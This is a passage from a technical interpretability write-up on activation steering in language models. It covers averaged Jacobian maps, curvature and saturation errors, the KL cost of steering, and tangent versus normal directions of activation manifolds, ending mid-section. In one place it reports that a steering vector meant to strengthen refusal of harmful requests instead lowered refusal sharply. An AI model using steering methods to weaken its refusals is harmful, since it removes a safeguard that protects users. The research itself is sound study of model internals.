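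Braun found that two properties of the training activations predict how reliably a vector steers. The vector is the average of the differences between activations for an answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector. Seven ways of wording the training prompts gave vectors with different directions but similar performance. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

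Both predictors concern the layer where the vector enters, before any later block has acted on it, so much of the unreliability may come from the vector and not from prompt-dependent routing. Unreliable steering can still be predictable. If a vector mostly fails to capture the behaviour, an accurate averaged map would predict a weak effect. But the averaged map makes the same prediction for every prompt, so it can't identify the questions on which a generally helpful vector will have the opposite effect. The Jacobian for each prompt could identify them if the failure already appears in the first-order effect.

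### One averaged map for each kind of prompt

A compromise would be to average separately over several kinds of prompt, such as code, conversation and Japanese text. Suppose kind $k$ makes up a fraction $p_k$ of the prompts and has its own averaged map $\bar J_k$. The mean squared averaging error of the single map then splits into

$$\mathbb{E}\|(J_x-\bar J)v\|^2 = \sum_k p_k\,\|(\bar J_k-\bar J)v\|^2 + \sum_k p_k\,\mathbb{E}_k\|(J_x-\bar J_k)v\|^2$$

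where $\mathbb{E}_k$ is the average over prompts of kind $k$. Separate maps remove the first sum and leave the second. They can't do worse on the prompts used to compute them, but they help only as far as the kinds differ in their average response to $v$.

In the earlier example, a direction's effect is $+1$ on 75% of prompts and $-1$ on the rest, and one map explains a share of 0.25. If the sign is always positive for code and always negative for conversation, two maps, one for each kind of prompt, explain everything. If there are instead equal numbers of both kinds, and the sign is positive on 90% of the code prompts and 60% of the conversations, the two average effects are 0.8 and 0.2, and the share explained rises only to $(0.64+0.04)/2 = 0.34$. If the sign is positive on 75% of prompts of each kind, the second map adds nothing.

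Some evidence suggests that Jacobians differ between kinds of prompt. Skifstad and colleagues compared Jacobians from code with those from Japanese text in three models, and with those from adversarial prompts in one. Jacobians aligned more strongly within each dataset than across datasets, though some alignment remained across them. But the alignment score ignores signs and input directions, so it doesn't show how much a separate averaged map for each kind of prompt would reduce the averaging error, and they did not build or test such maps.

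Topic may also be the wrong way to group prompts. In Ostrow and colleagues' artificial task, the previous token determined whether the current one had its ordinary or opposite meaning. Both cases occur in every sequence, so separating them would mean sorting positions by the previous token instead of sorting whole sequences. In a language model, the useful groups might similarly depend on which earlier positions a token attends to.

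Researchers could test this with little beyond the Jacobians they already compute. They could group the prompts or positions, average the Jacobians within each group, and compare $\bar J_k v$ and $\bar J v$ with $J_x v$ on held-out prompts. Random groups of the same sizes would be a control, and difference-of-means vectors would be a fairer choice for $v$ than J-lens vectors.

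## Large interventions, curvature and saturation

Separate maps for different kinds of prompt can reduce only the averaging error. The curvature error $r_x(\alpha v)$ would remain even with an exact Jacobian for every prompt, because each Jacobian is computed at the unsteered state and a strong steering vector moves the state far from that point.

### The second-order remainder

Let $f_x$ be the map, on prompt $x$, from the state $h$ at the steered layer to the state at a later layer. Its Taylor expansion along $v$ is

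$$f_x(h+\alpha v) = f_x(h) + \alpha J_x v + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,Q_x(v) + O(\alpha^3)$$

where $Q_x(v)$ is the second derivative of the later state with respect to $\alpha$, taken at $\alpha=0$. Doubling $\alpha$ doubles the predicted effect but quadruples the leading error, so the error doubles as a share of the effect. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) recommends small interventions for this reason.

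Averaging over prompts gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_x(h+\alpha v) - f_x(h)\big] = \alpha\bar J v + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[Q_x(v)] + O(\alpha^3)$$

The mean of $Q_x(v)$ remains even after the averaging error is gone. Adding more prompts doesn't help, because derivatives at unsteered states contain no information about it. For example, the functions $x$ and $x + x^2$ both have slope 1 at zero, so averaging slopes there gives the same prediction for both. At 0.1 their values are 0.10 and 0.11, a 10% difference, but at 1 the second is twice the first.

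The error grows as $\alpha^2$ only while the quadratic term is the largest term the linear map omits. If the true response levels off, or saturates, the linear prediction keeps growing, so the error eventually grows in proportion to $\alpha$.

### Rescaling a state to a fixed length

Normalisation alone is enough to cause saturation. Take the state $(1, 0)$, add $(0, \alpha)$, and rescale the result to length 1:

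$$\frac{(1,\ \alpha)}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

The derivative at $\alpha=0$ predicts that the second coordinate becomes $\alpha$ and that the first stays at 1.

| $\alpha$ | Second coordinate, predicted | Second coordinate, actual | First coordinate, predicted | First coordinate, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.0995 | 1 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.707 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.949 | 1 | 0.316 |

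At $\alpha=0.1$ the prediction is almost exact. At $\alpha=1$, where the added vector is as long as the state, the prediction is 41% too high, and at $\alpha=3$ it is more than three times too high.

The first coordinate represents what the state contained before steering. Its predicted change is zero, but it shrinks whether the push is positive or negative. For small $\alpha$, the first coordinate is about $1 - \alpha^2/2$ and the second is about $\alpha - \alpha^3/2$, so the quadratic error is entirely in the existing content. This error has the same sign on every prompt with this geometry, so averaging over prompts doesn't cancel it.

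### Attention weights and gated units

Attention weights add up to 1, so they saturate as well. If steering raises one position's score by $s$ and leaves the other scores alone, that position's weight changes from $a$ to

$$\frac{a\,e^s}{a\,e^s + 1 - a}$$

with initial slope $a(1-a)$. Suppose $s=4$. From a starting weight of 0.5, the linear prediction is 1.5, which is impossible, and the actual weight is 0.98. From a starting weight of 0.02, the prediction is 0.10 but the actual weight is 0.53. A linear forecast can therefore be far too low for a position that the head had been ignoring, and too high for one it was already attending to.

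Gated feed-forward units cause a different kind of error, because a closed gate has almost no slope. At an input of $-5$, the slope of the Swish function is only about $-0.03$, so the linear prediction is that raising the input by 7 lowers the value by about 0.19. The value actually rises by 1.8, because the gate opens. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that with ReLU units, a linear prediction is exact until some unit crosses zero. Smooth units and softmax attention give an error proportional to $\alpha^2$. A layer has thousands of such units, and a stronger push moves more of them across their thresholds.

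### How long the added vectors are

Whether curvature and saturation matter depends on the length of the added vector relative to the state, which $\alpha$ alone doesn't determine. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three models of similar size. At the layers they used, the state had a typical length of about 10 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets the strength as a fraction of the current state's length, and tests fractions from 0 to 1.

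Published interventions vary widely on this scale. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) adds vectors at most about 13% as long as the average state, and cites earlier work whose vector was nearly ten times as long as the state. In the normalisation example, a relative length of 0.13 gives an error below 1%, while a relative length of 10 gives a prediction of 10 for a coordinate that can't exceed 1.

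Even small vectors can reduce accuracy. In the same experiments, the largest vector that kept Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a multiplication task within five points of its original level was 1% of the state's length. The lost accuracy need not mean that linearity failed, since a small, perfectly linear change in the scores can replace a correct digit with a wrong one.

### Probabilities that rise and then fall

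Even if the network's token scores responded linearly to steering, the probabilities would not. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified model in which each context has a freely trained vector and a single matrix turns this vector into token scores. The steering vector is the difference between the mean vector of contexts that express a concept and the mean of contexts that don't. Adding it $\alpha$ times changes the probability of token $z$ to

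$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

where $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability in the first group of contexts minus that in the second. A token becomes more likely as long as its $M$ is above the current average, weighted by probability. But steering raises that average, so most tokens reach a peak and then decline, and only those with the largest $M$ keep rising.

These invented numbers show the effect for three tokens with $M$ equal to 1, 2 and 0:

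| Strength | *happy* ($M=1$) | *ecstatic* ($M=2$) | *the* ($M=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.02 |

Extrapolating from the initial slope gives a probability of 0.45 for *happy* at strength 4, three times the actual value. An averaged map should therefore predict scores, which the softmax then converts to probabilities, to avoid the error added by differentiating the probability itself.

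Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that the probabilities of tokens outside the target concept peak at lower steering strengths than those of tokens within it, and that the concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve. The strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the context, so no single strength is best for every prompt.

They tested the theory on eleven language models and twelve concepts, such as joy, evil and mathematics. Individual tokens showed the predicted rise and fall across models and concepts. To estimate the probability of a concept, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and had another model judge whether the concept was present. The resulting curves were mostly S-shaped, with exceptions where punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

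The simplified model has no layers and no normalisation, so for real transformers Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a separate result about extreme strengths. Every block normalises its input, which limits how much it can write to the residual stream, while the added vector stays in the stream and grows with $\alpha$. In the limit the token scores become

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(v)$$

on every prompt. This is the logit lens applied to the steering vector. At extreme strengths, then, the identity map predicts the scores exactly and the averaged map does not, because the later layers' contribution has become negligible. By then the output no longer depends on the prompt, so the limit is of little practical use, but it does mean that the averaged map's advantage over the identity must eventually disappear as the strength increases.

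### The cost of steering has no first-order term

A steering vector also disturbs predictions that it was not meant to change. The usual measure is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, show that for small $\alpha$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,v^\top G_x v, \qquad G_x = J_x^\top C_x J_x$$

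Here $J_x$ is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the token scores, and $C_x$ is $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, where $p$ is the vector of unsteered token probabilities. The divergence has no term proportional to $\alpha$ because it is zero without steering and can't be negative. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model, $v^\top G_x v$ is the variance of $M$ over the token probabilities, and they prove that the model's loss on its training text also rises with the square of $\alpha$ at first. On a million tokens of web text, the loss in all the models they tested had a minimum near zero strength and levelled off at large strengths, where the output no longer depended on the prompt.

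The averaged map can't predict the size of this disturbance, because effects of opposite sign cancel in $\bar J v$ but both add to the disturbance. Predicting the average disturbance requires the average of $G_x$, a weighted version of the matrix $\mathbb{E}[J_x^\top J_x]$, which measures how strongly later layers respond to a direction.

The quadratic formula is also accurate only over a limited range of strengths. In the three-token example, it gives a divergence of 0.06 at strength 1 (exact value 0.09) and 1.0 at strength 4 (exact value 3.1).

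Wang and colleagues use $G_x$ to choose, among all small changes that raise a concept's score by a given amount, the one with the least predicted disturbance. They tested this on three verb endings, such as the change from *run* to *running*, and measured the disturbance to unrelated tokens after each method had produced the same change in the verb. Five other steering methods typically caused 1.4 to 6.5 times as much disturbance as theirs in GPT-2 Small, and 1.8 to 3.6 times as much at the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. About three quarters of the way through the two larger models, their method's advantage over steering without $G_x$ was no longer significant.

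### Removing the high-curvature part of a steering vector

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) ask whether a few high-curvature directions cause steering to fail. For each task, they choose a token that signals the desired behaviour, such as "I" as the start of a refusal, and define a loss that is low when this token is likely. They use 12 prompts to estimate the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the steering vector, find the 15 directions along which the loss curves most, and subtract the vector's components along them.

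These components made up only 1–5% of the squared length of a difference-of-means vector, so removing them hardly changed the vector, but it greatly changed the vector's effect on generated text. In Qwen2.5-7B, the original vector was supposed to strengthen refusal of harmful requests but lowered it from 78% to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer. The cleaned vector raised it to between 88% and 98%. Across three models and three tasks, the cleaned vector did better in all 25 comparisons. When a vector had the opposite of its intended effect, reversing its sign was usually less effective than cleaning it.

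It would be natural to conclude that the network's nonlinearity had caused the failures, but the loss can curve even when the network is linear. Its second-derivative matrix is

$$\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[J_x^\top C_x J_x + \text{a term with the second derivatives of the token scores}\big]$$

with everything evaluated at the steered state. Azizi and colleagues say that the part with $J_x^\top C_x J_x$ usually dominates. It has the same form as the cost matrix $G_x$ and would be there in a perfectly linear network. The sharp directions are therefore mainly those to which the token scores respond strongly, and not necessarily those where a first-order prediction of the scores breaks down.

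Azizi and colleagues attribute the failures to Jacobians that vary erratically between inputs. In terms of the averaged map, the sharp directions would then have a large magnitude and low context coherence. They did not measure coherence, but could easily do so by comparing $\bar J v$ with the individual $J_x v$ for these directions. Their most direct evidence is that steering with the sharp part alone pushed the answer the wrong way on 53–100% of inputs. But random vectors also did so on 60–86% of inputs in most conditions, so the lower end of that range is weak evidence. The improvement in generated text is stronger evidence that removing these components helps, whatever the reason.

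Removing more is not always better. For sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, the benefit was largest with five directions removed and had declined by 25.

### Response curves at later layers

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, varied the strength of a steering vector and tracked its effect through the network. The vector was a weighted sum of SAE decoder vectors at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, designed to make the model ask a certain kind of question. Morise added it at one token at a time, using four positions in each of 200 prepared texts. He used a separate SAE at each of layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31 to record how often each latent was active, then computed how far these frequencies were from those in a set of target questions.

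At every layer, the distance changed smoothly with $\alpha$, roughly as a parabola, and reached its minimum at similar strengths. A nearly linear response would produce this pattern. If the frequencies change linearly with $\alpha$, their squared distance from a fixed target is a parabola, and the divergence Morise used behaves like a squared distance when the differences are small.

Later layers can therefore respond in an orderly way to a vector built from SAE features, at least on average. The curves pool many texts, so irregular responses on single prompts could cancel out. Morise also did not compare the curves with a prediction from derivatives. A parabola is weaker evidence of linearity than a direct measurement would be, since any smooth curve looks like a parabola near its minimum.

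### A linear search and a nonlinear one

If curvature mattered a great deal at the strengths people use, a search that takes it into account should find much better steering vectors than one based on derivatives. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, compare two such methods. Their own, Power Steering, finds the directions that a local Jacobian amplifies most. The older method, MELBO, uses nonlinear optimisation to find a vector of fixed length $R$ that changes the later state as much as possible. In simplified form, they solve

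$$\max_{\|v\|=1}\|J_x v\| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\|v\|=R}\|f_x(h+v)-f_x(h)\|$$

In the limit as $R$ goes to zero, the two problems have the same solution. Power Steering needs about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers, far fewer than MELBO.

Ayyub and Strand tested Power Steering and MELBO on Qwen3-14B with seven sets of questions about risks from advanced AI. Power Steering came close to MELBO on the scores of the answer tokens, but MELBO had a modest advantage in sampled text. Both methods steered more strongly than difference-of-means vectors and transferred better between question sets.

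The Jacobian at the unsteered state therefore contains most of the information needed to find an effective direction. The comparison provides less evidence about how well it predicts the size of the effect. In a smaller test on the same model, the experimenter computed twelve vectors with each method and kept those whose effects were large and grew linearly with strength, so some of the linearity came from this selection. At large strengths, the vectors from both methods also produced more replies that chose neither answer, which didn't happen with the difference-of-means vector.

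One version of that test was closer to the averaged map. It used the sum of the Jacobians over 32 prompts, which has the same singular vectors as their average. The resulting vectors performed about as well as those from a single prompt. In a related experiment on Qwen3-8B, the direction with the largest gain did not always change the output most.

### Why the order of effects can survive

If every effect passes through the same increasing function, saturation changes the sizes of the effects but not their order. In the normalisation example, predicted effects of 0.5, 1 and 3 become measured effects of 0.45, 0.71 and 0.95. The ratio of the largest to the smallest falls from six to about two, but the rank correlation between prediction and measurement is still 1.

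For token scores, the final normalisation has another effect. Let $h$ now be the final state, $w$ the change that steering causes in it, and $r$ and $r'$ the normalisation's divisor before and after steering. The score of token $t$ changes by

$$\frac{u_t^\top w}{r'} + u_t^\top h\left(\frac{1}{r'} - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

The first term rescales the predicted effects without changing their order. The second shrinks the token's original score, as the first coordinate shrank in the example, which can change the order. But if all the steering vectors in an experiment change the divisor by about the same amount, the shrinkage depends only on the token. Double-centring removes any such shift, which helps explain why Murphy and Brostow's predictions ranked effects fairly well in their 19-model test, even with vectors as long as the state.

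Their use of log-probabilities also helps. In the three-token example, the log-probabilities at strength 4 change by $+0.4$ for *happy*, $+4.4$ for *ecstatic* and $-3.6$ for *the*. The changes follow the order of $M$ at every positive strength, even though the probability of *happy* rises and then falls.

Sadeghi and Becker's linear prediction correlated well with the measured effects of steering but got some of their sizes wrong. They compared 14 steering directions, ranging from the difference between two class means to a direction adjusted to separate the classes better. The prediction assumes that only the part of a vector along the difference of means affects behaviour. Predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00 across three models and two concepts. But in Gemma, the predicted effects on truthfulness at three points along this range were 0.33, 0.53 and 0.58 of the effect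 of the difference of means, while the measured effects were 0.64, 1.07 and 1.03. The vectors were weak, so saturation is an unlikely cause. Sadeghi and Becker attribute the error to a large part of Gemma's difference of means that has no effect on behaviour.

The predicted order of effects no longer holds when they saturate at different intervention strengths. A gate that opens halfway through the range of strengths can turn a weak effect into the strongest one. An effect that depends on a head attending to a new position may first grow faster than predicted and then stop growing. Comparisons between many tokens for one vector should therefore be more robust than comparisons between vectors that act through different heads and gates.

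### Finding the usable range

The range over which a derivative is useful depends on the vector, the layer and the effect of interest, so it has to come from measurement. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, do this in GPT-2-style models. For a measured effect $\Delta(\alpha)$, such as the difference between two token scores, they compute the relative nonlinearity

$$\eta(\alpha) = \frac{|\Delta(\alpha) - \alpha\,\Delta'(0)|}{|\alpha\,\Delta'(0)|}$$

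They also add two vectors together and check whether the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects. At the site they examined in detail, both errors stayed mostly below 0.2 over the range they tested, but some other sites had strongly nonlinear responses. In the normalisation example, $\eta$ reaches 0.2 at $\alpha=0.75$, when the existing content has also shrunk by 20%.

For a given steering vector, one could proceed as follows:

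1. Express the strength as a fraction of the state's length, and choose several values from about 0.01 to 1. Very small values can give unreliable ratios, because rounding errors become as large as the effect.
2. Run each prompt with $+\alpha v$, with $-\alpha v$ and without steering.
3. Take half the difference between the two steered results. This removes the quadratic term and leaves $\alpha J_xv$ plus an error of order $\alpha^3$.
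4. Take the average of the two steered results and subtract the unsteered one. This leaves $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2Q_x(v)$ plus an error of order $\alpha^4$.
5. Stop where $\eta$ exceeds the chosen tolerance on too many prompts.

In the normalisation example, step 3 isolates the change in the second coordinate, and step 4 isolates the loss in the first. At small strengths, step 3 also gives the $J_xv$ used to measure the averaging error, so you don't need to compute a separate derivative.

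To choose a steering strength, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the point at which the output degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that expresses the concept most strongly while keeping the loss under a fixed limit. That strength may lie well beyond the linear range in which the averaged map predicts sizes correctly.

### Derivatives along the path of the intervention

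There is an exact way to include curvature while still using first derivatives. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$f_x(h+\alpha v) - f_x(h) = \alpha\left[\int_0^1 J_x(h + s\alpha v)\,ds\right]v$$

The matrix in brackets is the average Jacobian along the straight line from the unsteered state to the steered one. Its mean over prompts gives the exact average effect of steering at any strength, as $\bar J$ does at infinitesimal strength.

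Derivatives at a few points on the line can be enough for an accurate prediction. In the normalisation example with $\alpha=1$, the derivative at the start predicts 1 for the second coordinate, the derivative halfway along predicts 0.716, and the true value is 0.707. With $\alpha=3$, the halfway derivative gives 0.51, which is too low, but the average of derivatives at four evenly spaced points gives 0.948 against a true value of 0.949. Derivatives further along the line also predict the decrease in the first coordinate, where the derivative at the start predicts no change.

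The path-averaged matrix depends on $v$ and $\alpha$. Running the steered model takes less compute if we only need the effect of one vector at one strength. The matrix would be useful only if computing it for some vectors also predicted the effects of others. For example, averaging over states steered in many typical directions might give better predictions for a new direction. Testing this would require steering vectors left out of the average.

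Sometimes we can compute the integral without taking derivatives. Kunda and colleagues build steering vectors from the derivative of a state with respect to an adapter's strength, taken with the adapter off. Averaging that derivative over strengths from 0 to 1 gives the difference between the states with the adapter fully on and off, which we can measure with two ordinary runs.

Wang and colleagues ran the closest existing test of updated derivatives, using a method that reaches its target in 30 small steps. In GPT-2 Small, they recompute the Jacobian exactly at every step. In the two larger models, they estimate it once, at the unsteered state, and keep it fixed. They report that re-estimating it at each step took about 30 times as much computation and was less accurate, because the errors in the new estimates outweighed the benefit of updating it.

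This doesn't show that the Jacobian stays constant along the path. The Jacobian estimate was a randomised approximation that kept only 50 directions, and with a more precise estimate, updating it might have worked better than keeping it fixed. The method also continued to update the output probabilities and the direction that raises the concept's score, so only part of the calculation relied on the old Jacobian. The Jacobian came from a single prompt, so the result isn't evidence about averaging over prompts.

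Wang and colleagues also studied a small artificial model where they could compute the least disruptive direction exactly. They derived a radius within which their quadratic formula for the disruption is guaranteed to be accurate, then took steps typically 82 to 1,183 times as long. The direction from the formula still had a cosine of at least 0.997 with the exact one. The guaranteed radius is a worst-case figure and can be far too small, but the result agrees with the comparison between Power Steering and MELBO, in which derivatives at the starting point still predicted direction well at strengths where they are not guaranteed to predict size.

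## Directions along which real activations never vary

A local Jacobian has a column for every coordinate of the residual stream, so it gives a response to a change in any direction. Real activations vary along far fewer directions. The averaged map therefore mixes the network's responses to changes that text causes with its responses to changes that only an experimenter can make.

### Tangent and normal directions

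*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the intrinsic dimension of activations, which is the number of independent ways they vary locally. In six models with residual streams 768 to 2,048 coordinates wide, the estimate peaked at about 19–22, or 1–3% of the width. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) also reports that activations settle on low-dimensional sets as they pass through the layers, while token embeddings use nearly the whole space.

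Activations that vary in only about 20 dimensions locally may still span many more overall. A circle is locally one-dimensional but spans a plane, and a longer curve could wind through thousands of dimensions. So a direction that no text produces in one context may be ordinary in another.

If the data lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, a small move along the circle from the point $(1,0)$ is almost straight up or down, so $(0,1)$ is the tangent direction there. The direction $(1,0)$ points straight off the circle and is the normal direction. At the point $(0,1)$, the tangent direction is $(1,0)$ and the normal direction is $(0,1)$. Any small push is the sum of a tangent part and a normal part.

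We can determine the response to the tangent part from ordinary data by comparing outputs at neighbouring points on the circle, but these data don't determine the response to the normal part. For example, $x^2+y^2$ and the constant function 1 are equal everywhere on the circle, but at $(1,0)$ their slopes in the normal direction are 2 and 0.

Mackey and colleagues divide the averaged map in the same way. With $P_T$ and $P_N$ for the projections onto the tangent and normal directions at each state,

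$$\bar J = \mathbb{E}[J_xP_T] + \mathbb{E}[J_xP_N]$$

### What the data determine

Mackey and colleagues interpret the tangent term using the linear representation hypothesis, which describes a state as a sum of a few feature directions with positive strengths, $h = \sum_j a_jc_j$. Changing the strength $a_j$ moves the state along $c_j$, so the tangent directions at a state are the directions of the features active there.

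They assume that the feature directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and that the strengths are independent, each following the positive half of a bell curve with scale $\sigma_i$. For a fixed set of active features, they prove that the tangent term sends $c_i$ to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[a_i\,\big(f(h) - f(h - a_ic_i)\big)\big]$$

where $f$ is the map to the later layer. This is a weighted average of the output when the feature is present, minus the same average when it is absent. States with a stronger feature count for more. The formula contains no derivatives, so the network's outputs on data are enough to compute it. With one feature, $\sigma=1$ and $f(a)=a^2$, the average slope is $\mathbb{E}[2a]\approx1.60$, and the formula gives the same value, $\mathbb{E}[a\cdot a^2]\approx1.60$.

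Mackey and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are too strong for real language models. A more general theorem of theirs needs only a smooth data region and a smooth density of data on it, with limits on how the function behaves far away. The tangent term then depends only on the shape of the region, the density and the outputs at states within it. For data spread evenly around the circle, it is

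$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f\,P_T] = \mathbb{E}[f(h)\,h^\top]$$

For $f(x,y)=x$, the tangent term is $(\tfrac12, 0)$, and the normal term supplies the other half of the full gradient, which is $(1,0)$ everywhere. So the tangent term can be smaller than the true derivative even when the function is linear.

### Equal outputs with different averaged maps

The normal term depends on how the network extends beyond the data. Mackey and colleagues prove how much freedom this leaves. Their theorem has these conditions:

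- The data lie on a smooth region (a properly embedded manifold) with fewer dimensions than the space around it.
- The function $f$ is smooth on the whole space, and its derivative has a finite average over the data.
- $K$ is the set of directions that are tangent to the region at almost every data point.
- $B$ is a matrix that sends every direction in $K$ to zero.

Then there is another smooth function $g$ that equals $f$ at every point of the data region and has the averaged map

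$$\bar J_g = \bar J_f + B$$

If no direction is tangent at almost every point, $B$ can be any matrix at all.

The condition on $K$ ensures that $f$ and $g$ have the same derivative along any direction in which the data always vary. If the data lie on a straight line, this covers the direction of the line, which is tangent at every point. On a circle, no direction is tangent at every point, so the condition does not ensure this for any fixed direction.

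For the circle, we can write the second function down. Let $f(x,y)=x$ and

$$g(x,y) = x + (x^2+y^2-1)(b_1x+b_2y)$$

The added term is zero on the circle, so $f$ and $g$ agree on all data. Its gradient there is $2(b_1x+b_2y)(x,y)$. Since $x^2$ and $y^2$ both average $\tfrac12$ around the circle and $xy$ averages 0, the mean of this gradient is $(b_1,b_2)$. The averaged map of $f$ is $(1,0)$, so the averaged map of $g$ is $(1+b_1,b_2)$. This is zero when $b=(-1,0)$ and $(0,5)$ when $b=(-1,5)$.

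The theorem shows that such a smooth function exists, but not that a transformer can represent it or that training would produce it. Mackey and colleagues expect training and the network's limited capacity to constrain the normal term. They also showed in LLaMA-3.2 3B that a J-lens readout can change while the model's outputs stay almost the same.

### A network that uses both circles and lines

The tangent directions also help distinguish features stored along straight lines from those stored on curves, because a state is parallel to its tangent on a line through the origin but perpendicular to it on a circle centered at the origin.

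Mackey and colleagues tested this on a small network with a 16-dimensional residual stream. The network learned to add two numbers modulo 53 and, at the same time, to reproduce an eight-entry vector with two active entries. It represented the numbers on two circles that together spanned four dimensions, and the vector's entries along directions in another eight dimensions.

When the experimenters kept only the tangent part of each state, the network still reproduced the vector almost perfectly, but its accuracy at addition fell to chance. When they kept only the normal part, the network could still add, but it reproduced the vector much less accurately.

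This worked well with tangent directions estimated by taking the variation among similar input tokens and carrying it forward with the Jacobians of the earlier layers. Estimates from neighbouring activations were much noisier. The circles in this network are also nearly perfect, and other curves would not separate as cleanly.

### Restricting the map makes readings worse

Mackey and colleagues first applied the unchanged averaged map to only the tangent part of each state. The typical rank of the correct concept improved from 462 to 137 in Qwen, from 251 to 170 in OLMo and from 24 to 19 in LLaMA. Using only the normal part gave much worse readings in all three models. Most of the content the J-lens can read therefore seems to lie in the tangent part.

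They then expected a map restricted to tangent directions to work well too, but it did not. The next table gives the median rank of the correct token over 371 prompts (lower is better).

| Model | Full averaged map | Tangent term only | Normal term only | Identity (logit lens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 24 | 84 | 46 | 39 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 14 | 125 | 13 | 10 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 5 | 34 | 6 | 6 |

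The tangent term did worse than both the full map and the identity in every model. On intermediate results in arithmetic, however, it beat the full map in Qwen, with a median rank of 7 against 35, though the identity did better than both, with a median rank of 3.

Mackey and colleagues attribute the poor readings to cancellation during averaging. At layer 24 of Qwen, restricting a single prompt's Jacobian to its tangent directions left a matrix 46% as large as the full one. After averaging, the restricted map was 16% as large as the full one. At the same layer of LLaMA, the figures were 30% and 11%.

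Most of this cancellation could come from changes in the tangent directions between prompts, rather than from the network responding differently to the same push. Each prompt has its own tangent directions, so the restriction keeps a different part of each Jacobian. If the tangent spaces were oriented at random, independently of the Jacobians, the average projection would be the identity times $k/d$, where $k$ is the number of tangent dimensions and $d$ is the width of the stream. The coherence of the restricted map would then be $k/d$ times that of the full map. At layer 24, this ratio would be about 0.09 in Qwen and 0.08 in LLaMA. The measured ratio was 0.13 in both.

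Cancellation explains OLMo's results less well. OLMo's restricted map kept more of its coherence in late layers than the other two models' maps did, but it gave the worst readings. Mackey and colleagues suspect that their estimate of OLMo's tangent directions is poor, because it barely overlaps with the estimate from neighbouring activations. In Qwen, adding more text continued to improve the restricted map, so some of Qwen's deficit may be sampling noise.

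The good readings from the normal term are also less surprising than they look, because the estimated tangent spaces had only about 3–17% of the stream's dimensions and the normal term covered the rest. These experiments show that discarding the normal directions loses useful information, but not that this information describes how the network processes ordinary text.

### For steering, the full map is the relevant one

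Adding a vector can move activations outside the region that natural activations occupy. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) compared natural activations with those produced by three common methods, including shifting along a difference of means and substituting an SAE's reconstruction. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differ from one another.

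Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered state almost surely matches no state that any prompt produces. The proof rules out only exact matches. There are only countably many prompts, so even a tiny random push would almost surely miss all of their states. The proof doesn't show how far steering moves a state from the data.

For a small added vector, the first-order effect is $J_xv$, with both the tangent and the normal part of $v$. The full averaged map gives the mean of this effect, while the tangent term would omit part of it. The theorem about $f$ and $g$ is no objection here, because the two functions really do respond differently to a push off the circle, and each averaged map describes its own function correctly. But ordinary runs can't reveal which response a network has. One has to differentiate the network or intervene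 on it. (Mackey and colleagues measured only readings, so their experiments don't test the full map on steering.)

Activations on real text can hardly vary at all along the directions that the full map amplifies most. Ostrow and colleagues prove that one of these directions may account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance in activations. For example, if the later state is $x+100y$, the most amplified direction is almost exactly $y$, even if the data vary by about 1 along $x$ and only 0.001 along $y$.

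Steering in a straight line can also cause problems when a feature is curved. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. At layer 28, the activations for the seven answers lay in order around a loop. When they moved the activation along the loop, the probability passed smoothly from one day to the next. When they moved it in a straight line between two days, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

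No single vector moves every day to the next one on such a loop. On the unit circle, a small anticlockwise step from $(1,0)$ points along $(0,1)$, but from $(-1,0)$ it points along $(0,-1)$. An averaged map could correctly predict the effect of either vector without helping to find a single vector that works for every day.

### For following a feature, it can mislead

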